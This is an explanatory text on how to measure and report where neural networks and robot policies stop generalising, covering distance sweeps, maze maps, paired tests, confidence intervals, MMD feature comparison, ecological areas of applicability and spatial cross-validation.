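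In a sweep, researchers change one quantity by increasing amounts and measure accuracy at each step. Singh and Kanjilal did this by moving a robot's target object in steps of 7 centimetres. If we draw straight lines between their measurements, the success rate of the policy π0.5 falls below 90 per cent at about 7 centimetres, below 50 per cent at 16 to 17, and below 10 per cent at 26 to 28, depending on the direction. Researchers could therefore describe the same results as "fails beyond 7 centimetres" or "works up to 26 centimetres" by choosing a different success rate as the boundary. If they choose that rate after seeing the curve, they can make a policy look robust or fragile.

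Fixing a threshold for the success rate in advance can still leave the boundary unclear. When the object moved in one of the two directions, RageVLA succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at 7 centimetres, 88 per cent at 14 and 90.5 per cent at 21. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it would fail at 14 centimetres but pass at 21. This reversal is probably due to chance, because with 200 attempts at each distance the margin of error is up to 7 percentage points. One remedy is to place the boundary at the first distance where even the upper end of the margin of error is below the threshold.

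A sweep also provides little evidence about other changes. For example, at 21 centimetres, π0.5 succeeded in 39.5 per cent of attempts in one direction and 18.5 per cent in the other. LIBERO-PRO's position swaps can't form a sweep because the size of each change depends on which objects are swapped.

In a sweep over size, a score that counts only completely correct pictures can fall as the pictures grow, even if accuracy per pixel stays the same. A network that gets each pixel right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, with independent errors, would complete 92 per cent of 9×9 pictures without a mistake but only 17 per cent of 42×42 pictures. If the boundary is set where half the pictures are completely correct, it would be at about 26×26. Reporting accuracy per pixel as well makes this effect visible.

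### Maps over two quantities

One maze study measured accuracy for many combinations of maze size and loop parameter. When accuracy is plotted against both, the generalisation boundary is a line. The plot can show that a network handles larger mazes and mazes with loops, but not large mazes with loops. Varying size and the loop parameter separately would miss this failure.

Mapping both maze size and loop parameter takes many tests. Ten sizes and ten loop parameters with 1,000 mazes per combination would require 100,000 mazes, and large mazes are slow to solve. Knutson and colleagues used only 100 mazes per size in their separate size test because the largest ones took hours of computing. A map also doesn't show the effects of properties that stay fixed. For example, if every maze starts in a dead end, the map can't show that the network fails from other starting positions.

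The shape of the line depends on how researchers define the two quantities. The same loop parameter produces more loops in a larger maze, so a network that fails whenever a maze has three or more loops would seem on this map to get worse as mazes get larger. If the map showed the number of loops instead, that network's line would be straight.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

Researchers can also test a network on two versions of a scene that differ in only one detail, as in the Flip Test. If the network's success changes consistently with that detail, the detail is very likely the cause.

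Comparing only the average scores discards most of the information in the pairs. If a network solves 70 per cent of the original scenes and 70 per cent of the altered ones, its result may differ between the two scenes in anywhere from none to 60 per cent of the pairs. The programs that located body joints had nearly equal averages despite such differences.

To judge whether a change does harm, researchers look at the pairs in which the network succeeds on only one version. Suppose 10 of 20 pairs are like this, and the network fails on the altered version in 9 of them. If the change made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

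Comparing pairs of layouts can show that a detail matters, but not how large a change the network tolerates. The detail can also be hard to isolate. For example, the upright mirrors were also obstacles.

### How many tests are enough

A robot policy that fails all 20 attempts may still have a true success rate above zero. If its rate is p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 2.5 per cent when p is about 17 per cent, the upper end of the exact 95 per cent interval. The household robot that failed all 20 attempts from new positions in the kitchen could therefore have a true success rate of up to about 17 per cent there. It had succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts from familiar positions, for which the interval is 75 to 99.9 per cent. The intervals are far apart, so 20 attempts from each set of positions were enough to show a difference.

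DT-Net solved all 100 mazes of 99×99 squares, but this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 96 per cent. To support a claim of at least 99 per cent by the same standard, a network would have to solve about 370 mazes without a failure, or about 3,700 for a claim of at least 99.9 per cent.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. The 200 attempts at each distance in the robot sweep consisted of ten tasks with 20 starting arrangements each. If a policy always succeeds or always fails at each task, the 200 attempts provide only as much information as ten independent attempts. The interval also applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to others from the same training procedure.

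### Comparing a network's internal values

Most of these designs need the right answer for every altered layout. In the concrete study, a conventional program takes 1.39 seconds to calculate the answer for a large block, and the network takes 0.16 seconds. Using the conventional program to check every prediction would therefore lose the time the network saves. The mirror error can be measured without the right answers, but only where mirroring has a known effect on the answer.

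Fourel and colleagues instead measure how much a new block differs from the training blocks in the network's *features*, the internal values it calculates from the picture. They use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a standard statistic for comparing two collections. Let x and x′ stand for the features of training blocks, and y and y′ for those of new blocks. Then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

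where k measures how similar two sets of features are. In words, the formula adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both collections come from the same source, these averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The similarity usually has the form

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

so it is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of σ and about 0.01 at a distance of 3σ.

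For each network trained on one kind of block, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record the features of 160 training blocks at one layer in the first half of the network, and set σ to the median distance between them.
2. Compare another 32 blocks from the training set with these 160. The average result is the baseline.
3. Compare each new block with the same 160 and average the results for each kind of block.
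4. Calculate the relative MMD, which is (MMD of the new blocks − baseline) / baseline.

A relative MMD near zero means that the new blocks look about as familiar as the training blocks. The amount of stone affected relative MMD much more than the shape of the stones did. Across the four kinds of block, the correlation between relative MMD and prediction error was between 0.86 and 0.99 for the four networks.

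These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because each is calculated from only four points. Under the usual assumptions, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.86 or stronger, in either direction, about 14 per cent of the time. Fourel and colleagues also justify their choice of layer by its strong correlation with the error. If they chose the layer for this reason, the method may do worse on a new problem.

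The measure detects unfamiliar features, which do not always lead to errors. It identified blocks with 20 per cent stones as unfamiliar to the networks trained with 40 per cent, but those networks still predicted them fairly well. Missing a failure is more dangerous. On the flag boards, a network that always goes to the top-left block may not use the flag at all. Moving the flag would then hardly change the network's features, so the MMD would stay low even though the network failed. Comparing the boards directly would reveal the change.

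### The area of applicability

Ecologists have a similar problem when they predict a map from field samples. One global map of soil worms included predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, where there were no samples. Ecologists often use *random forests*, which average many decision trees, rather than neural networks, but random forests are also unreliable far from their training data.

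*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020; journal version 2021) proposes a way to mark the *area of applicability*, the part of a map where a model's reported error should hold. The reported error comes from *cross-validation*, which divides the samples into groups called folds, trains the model on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing.

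The method compares the conditions at each place, such as temperature and rainfall, with those at the samples:

1. Put all the measured conditions on a common scale by subtracting the average of each and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each condition by its importance in the trained model, so that irrelevant ones hardly count.
3. For a new place, find the distance d to the most similar sample. The distance is in these weighted conditions, not in kilometres.
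4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of samples. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
5. Calculate the same index for every sample, using the most similar sample from a different fold. The 95th percentile of these values is the limit, and places above it are outside the area.

If the distance from the new place to the most similar sample is 2.46 and the average distance between samples is 2.29, the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. The new place therefore differs more from the most similar sample than samples differ from each other on average.

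Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks, for which they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. In one example with values between 0 and 1, cross-validation estimated a typical error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The index was also a better guide to the errors than disagreement between the random forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty. The trees can produce similar wrong predictions when conditions are unlike any in their training data.

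Over all 972 tasks, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best-fitting of six possible limits using the same tasks. They acknowledge that another limit might work better for other kinds of simulation. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a place is now outside the area if its dissimilarity exceeds what occurred during cross-validation.

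A model may happen to be right at a place outside the area, and it can be wrong at a place inside if the same temperature and rainfall have different effects in different regions. Mazes and camera images can't be compared using a short list of conditions, which is one reason to compare a network's features instead.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

The area depends on how researchers form the folds. *Random* cross-validation assigns samples to folds at random. If the samples are clustered, almost every test sample then has a close neighbour in the training data, much like a maze whose mirror image is in the training set. *Spatial* cross-validation avoids this by holding out whole regions or clusters.

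Random and spatial cross-validation can give very different scores for the same map. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of a leaf property that had an R² of 0.62 with random folds and 0.30 with spatial folds, where 1 would be perfect.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust results from spatial cross-validation, which tests a model on whole regions held back from training. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) quotes Meyer and colleagues, who in 2019 called the method "essential in preventing overoptimistic model performance", and Wadoux and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that it has "no theoretical underpinning". Wadoux and colleagues object that it makes the test artificially hard when most places on the map are close to a sample. Both sides agree that the best test uses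 new samples from randomly chosen places across the whole map, so the dispute is about what to do when those samples aren't available.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended a simulation by Wadoux and colleagues that predicts the amount of plant material in an Amazon forest. Random folds estimated the map's accuracy well when the samples were spread at random, but made the map look more accurate than it was when they were clustered. Spatial folds made it look less accurate than it was when the samples were spread at random. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend a third method, which chooses the folds so that test samples are about as far from the training samples as the places on the map are from the nearest sample.

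This method gave reliable estimates for three of the four arrangements of samples. In the fourth, the model had to predict an entirely new region, and every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error. Estimates improved when the researchers counted only places inside the area of applicability. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated landscape, and members of the team had helped develop both methods.

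The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) distinguishes the accuracy of one particular map from a model's performance on independent data. Similarly, holding back a whole family of mazes tests whether a network can handle a kind of layout it wasn't trained on, which a random test set from the same generator can't test.

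### Averages that hide the failure

OpenVLA scored 52 per cent overall on LIBERO-PRO, although it failed every test in which the objects swapped places or the task changed. π0.5 scored 53 per cent overall, but only 11 per cent on moved objects and changed tasks. Singh and Kanjilal object that the overall score also includes changes that a policy can handle by repeating a learned movement, such as a new wording of the instruction.

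Adding harmless changes to a benchmark raises a policy's average score even if the policy has not improved. A policy that scores 95 per cent on each of two harmless changes and zero on each of two harmful ones averages 47.5 per cent. With two more harmless changes, its average would be 63 per cent.

Singh and Kanjilal prefer to average only the tests with moved objects and changed tasks. RageVLA scores 55 per cent on this measure, far ahead of π0.5. But the measure leaves out changes in appearance and wording, where π0.5 does better, averaging 96 per cent to RageVLA's 83 per cent. Reporting a separate result for each kind of change is safer.

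### Changes that alter the task

Some failures in a sweep occur because the task was impossible, not because the network generalised poorly. At 35 centimetres in one direction, RageVLA succeeded in 44.5 per cent of all attempts but 83 per cent of the possible ones. At 28 centimetres in the other direction, leaving out the impossible attempts raised its success rate from 49.5 to 55 per cent. If the boundary is set at 50 per cent success, its position therefore depends on whether impossible attempts are counted.

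Zhou and colleagues intended every changed task to remain physically possible, but in some of the files the basket was off the table. Researchers therefore need to check each layout. A search program can confirm that a maze has a route, and researchers can at least check that a robot's arm can reach the object.

Changing a layout can also change the right answer. If the instruction is to pick up "the bowl next to the plate", moving that bowl across the table may mean that no bowl fits the description, or that a different one does. Singh and Kanjilal moved objects only slightly in tasks with such instructions. A scoring program that accepts only one of several shortest routes through a maze would also count some correct answers as failures.

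### A checklist for reporting a boundary

- Describe the training layouts, including what never varies in them.
- Name the quantity that changes, its unit and what stays fixed.
- State the score and the required level, and choose both before running the test.
- Check that every altered layout has a solution and that the expected answer is still right. Report how many layouts failed this check.
- Give the result for each kind and amount of change before giving any average.
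- Give the number of tests and an interval for each result, and say whether tests share a task or a scene.
- Train more than one network with different random seeds, and report each one's boundary.
- If a measure without labels sets the boundary, check it against true errors on layouts that played no part in choosing the measure or its limit.
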